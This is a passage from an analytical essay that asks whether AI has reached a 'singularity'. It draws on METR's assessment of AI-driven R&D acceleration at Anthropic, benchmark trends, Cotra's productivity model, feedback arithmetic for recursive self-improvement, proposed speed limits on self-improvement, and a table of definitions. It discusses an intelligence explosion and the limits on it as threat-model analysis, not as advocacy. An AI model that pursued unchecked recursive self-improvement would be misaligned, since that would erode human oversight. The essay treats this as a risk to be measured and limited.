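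The clearest sign that the growth rate has risen is METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and about every four months according to more recent estimates. A runaway process would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, so a single drop is not enough. METR's test can no longer be used to check for further shrinking, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

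The time horizon could become infinite without the model having infinite ability. If a model succeeded at 60% of tasks however long they were, METR's curve would never fall to 50%, and the formula would give no upper limit even though the model still failed 40% of tasks. Hutter's rescaled chess score similarly reaches infinity without infinite ability.

Epoch's index also shows one acceleration, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The rate has hardly changed since then, and the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took thirteen months. A steady rate in points may not mean steady progress, since nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the one from 140 to 150.

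Scores on the other two tests can't exceed 100%, which makes sudden rises likely. Suppose a model's ability grows by the same amount every three months, and its chance of solving a problem follows the usual S-shaped curve. Its scores might then be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. The gains get larger each time, although ability grows at a constant rate. Above 50%, the gains shrink, and the test soon stops measuring further improvement.

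Epoch corrected the FrontierMath problems between the two dates, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different sets. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation published both scores on the same day, but a reader who saw the lower score first could easily have mistaken the difference for progress.

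Anthropic's index measures something closer to Amodei's claim, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude "leads". In September the company also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is compatible with the index, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic had reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. That figure is self-reported too, and on GitHub large increases in code led to much smaller increases in finished software.

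Adding companies' revenues together can make growth seem to accelerate when no single company's growth has sped up. In May 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

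### An inspection inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores for released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees.

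According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

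Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A company may also tune its models towards the tests it uses internally, which would make scores rise faster than general ability.

Epoch's public index has risen at a nearly constant rate over the same period, but this doesn't contradict METR. The public index follows the best released model from any company, while METR also had data on unreleased Anthropic models. A company that used to be behind can double its pace without speeding up the public frontier. A single year of data is also too little to distinguish a lasting change of pace from one large jump. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 15, its pace doubles for that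 year and then returns to normal.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

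Insiders and outsiders therefore see different rates of progress, as in Hutter's simulated society, but here the difference comes from secrecy rather than speed. It would largely disappear if Anthropic published its newest models and its methods.

The disagreement about whether progress has doubled also has practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market flotation documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues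 that the company has already crossed it.

METR's figures alone do not settle the matter. Its estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and if AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Cotra's reading relies on the words "expect" and "plausibly", which make the threshold easier to reach than a strict test of a twofold effect would. METR partly supports her. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

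### Researchers in a time warp

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models, citing its small sample, its wording and how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The reports are weak evidence that productivity actually rose by a factor of 12, because the programmers in METR's first trial did not know whether AI had made them faster or slower.

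Cotra finds the figure plausible because a simple model gives a similar one. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still adds one, algorithms would have to add three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the old progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

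Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that their labour and the experiments are equally important, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. If it grew with labour to the power 0.7, tripling the rate would take only about five times as much labour, while a power of 0.3 would require almost forty times as much. Cotra says that a figure substantially above or below ten is plausible.

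She compares a tenfold gain to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble", where time runs ten times as fast as it does for everyone else. These researchers would be insiders in a speed explosion, except that only their work speeds up. Their brains run at the usual speed, so they can see the change in how much they finish in a day. Experiments stay outside the bubble, so a training run that takes a calendar month would delay a researcher inside it for ten months, just as the factories delayed Yudkowsky's chip designers.

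### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A twofold acceleration is compatible with an intelligence explosion and also with feedback that soon fades out. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of the same size. One improvement made by people then produces a total of

*1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)*

as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 1/2, the total is 2, so AI's help doubles what people achieve and then stops there. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* reaches 1, the series has no limit, and this is where Yudkowsky's strong claim about an intelligence explosion begins to apply. The sum leaves out how long each improvement takes, but it shows that people can accept METR's estimate and still disagree about whether an explosion has started.

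Cunningham and co-authors argued in a September paper that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which in this simple model means a *k* below 1. The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with strong feedback. METR's later assessment included data on unreleased models that neither Naam nor Cunningham's team had seen.

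The value of *k* can also change. In November METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that better AI will speed researchers up still more, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from the same report, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck. More than twenty researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, were more cautious in a September paper. They wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would be able to automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

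Part of Cotra's own argument counts against the naive extrapolation. If discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. The rise in reported productivity from about six times to twelve could accompany either accelerating progress or a steady pace. Test scores over the next year or so should help show which is happening, if someone outside the companies can see them.

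Anthropic has also begun to limit the feedback deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to The Straits Times, he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. A fixed delay keeps the intervals between generations from shrinking to zero, as the month of factory work does in the speed explosion.

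The length of the delay matters a great deal. If each generation could make the next 10% better and the delay were the only limit, a 14-day delay would allow about 26 generations a year and a twelvefold improvement. A 60-day delay would allow six generations and a 1.8-fold improvement, and a 90-day delay four generations and a 1.5-fold improvement. A 14-day delay would probably change little at present, because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every five or six weeks. A delay also doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last.

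If the speed limits worked, they would also make a singularity harder to identify, because growth could stay below an explosive rate due to either weak feedback or the limits themselves. Amodei wrote in September that progress at a slower pace "will still seem fast".

### Whether any system is above the human level

Even self-sustaining acceleration would not meet Vinge's or Good's criteria unless it produced intelligence greater than ours. After Altman's podcast interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered several definitions of the singularity in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and argued that we had not reached it under any of them. He pointed out that people can still switch AI off, have not merged with it and can see some way into the future. He added that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again.

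The hiring is weak evidence about intelligence, since a company might rehire people only because the machines cost more than expected. Marcus's argument from Good's ultraintelligent machine is much stronger. He listed ten things that a system at least as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counted no more than two that current AI could manage. He doesn't expect a singularity this decade, and doubts that there will ever be a single moment that people later call the singularity.

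Some of the most striking results came after he wrote. GPT-6 Astra finished FrontierMath's hardest tier in September. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. He wrote that the proof originally filled 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

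If the proof is correct, it is progress that no person could follow in the ordinary way. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months for the first version and 21 hours for the second. People can still trust the result, because a simple program can check the steps. A superhuman achievement in one field can therefore be well established even if observers can't understand it.

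Superhuman ability in one field does not meet Good's standard, or a definition of superhuman intelligence as ability above the best humans across most intellectual tasks. Current abilities are uneven. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged in early December that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", which describes an unfinished process. Nobody has agreed on how many domains count as most, so careful observers may eventually date the arrival of superhuman intelligence to different years.

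The proof is also credited jointly to a person and a machine. One of Vinge's four routes to the singularity was an interface that connects people and computers so closely that the pair counts as superhuman. A mathematician working with Claude may be an early example, at least in mathematics. But Vinge did not say how close the connection has to be, and a loose enough standard would include a person using a calculator.

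### The definitions against the evidence

The table compares the main definitions with the evidence available in early December 2026. "Cannot decide" means the evidence is compatible with either answer.

| Definition | What it requires | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam, reporting von Neumann | Accelerating progress that appears to approach a point past which human life cannot go on as before | Meets it for AI, as an approach. People have not reached the point itself. |
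| Good's intelligence explosion | A machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity and designs better machines | Fails. AI still needs people to build its successors. |
| Vinge | Technology creates greater than human intelligence | Fails for machines on their own. Cannot decide for people working closely with them. |
| Kurzweil | A period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly | Cannot decide. Only later events can show that a change was irreversible. |
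| Yudkowsky's intelligence-explosion school, strong claim | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size | Cannot decide. Progress at Anthropic may have doubled, but feedback below this level could do that. |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer understand or foresee events | Cannot decide. Forecasts differ widely, but nobody has set a standard for when forecasting has failed. |
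| Chalmers, loose sense | Ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences | Meets it for AI, if one or two measured accelerations are enough. The evidence doesn't cover technology as a whole. |
| Chalmers, moderate sense | An intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism | Fails, for the same reason as Good's. |
| Hutter, and Chalmers's very strict sense | Infinite change in finite time | Fails. Every measured change is finite. |
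| Eden | Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence | Fails, because there is no superintelligence. |
| Nordhaus | Economic growth above 20% a year | Fails. World output grows by about 3% a year. |
| Altman in 2025 | Gradual, accelerating change in which wonders become routine | Meets it, but so would almost any decade of steady exponential growth. |
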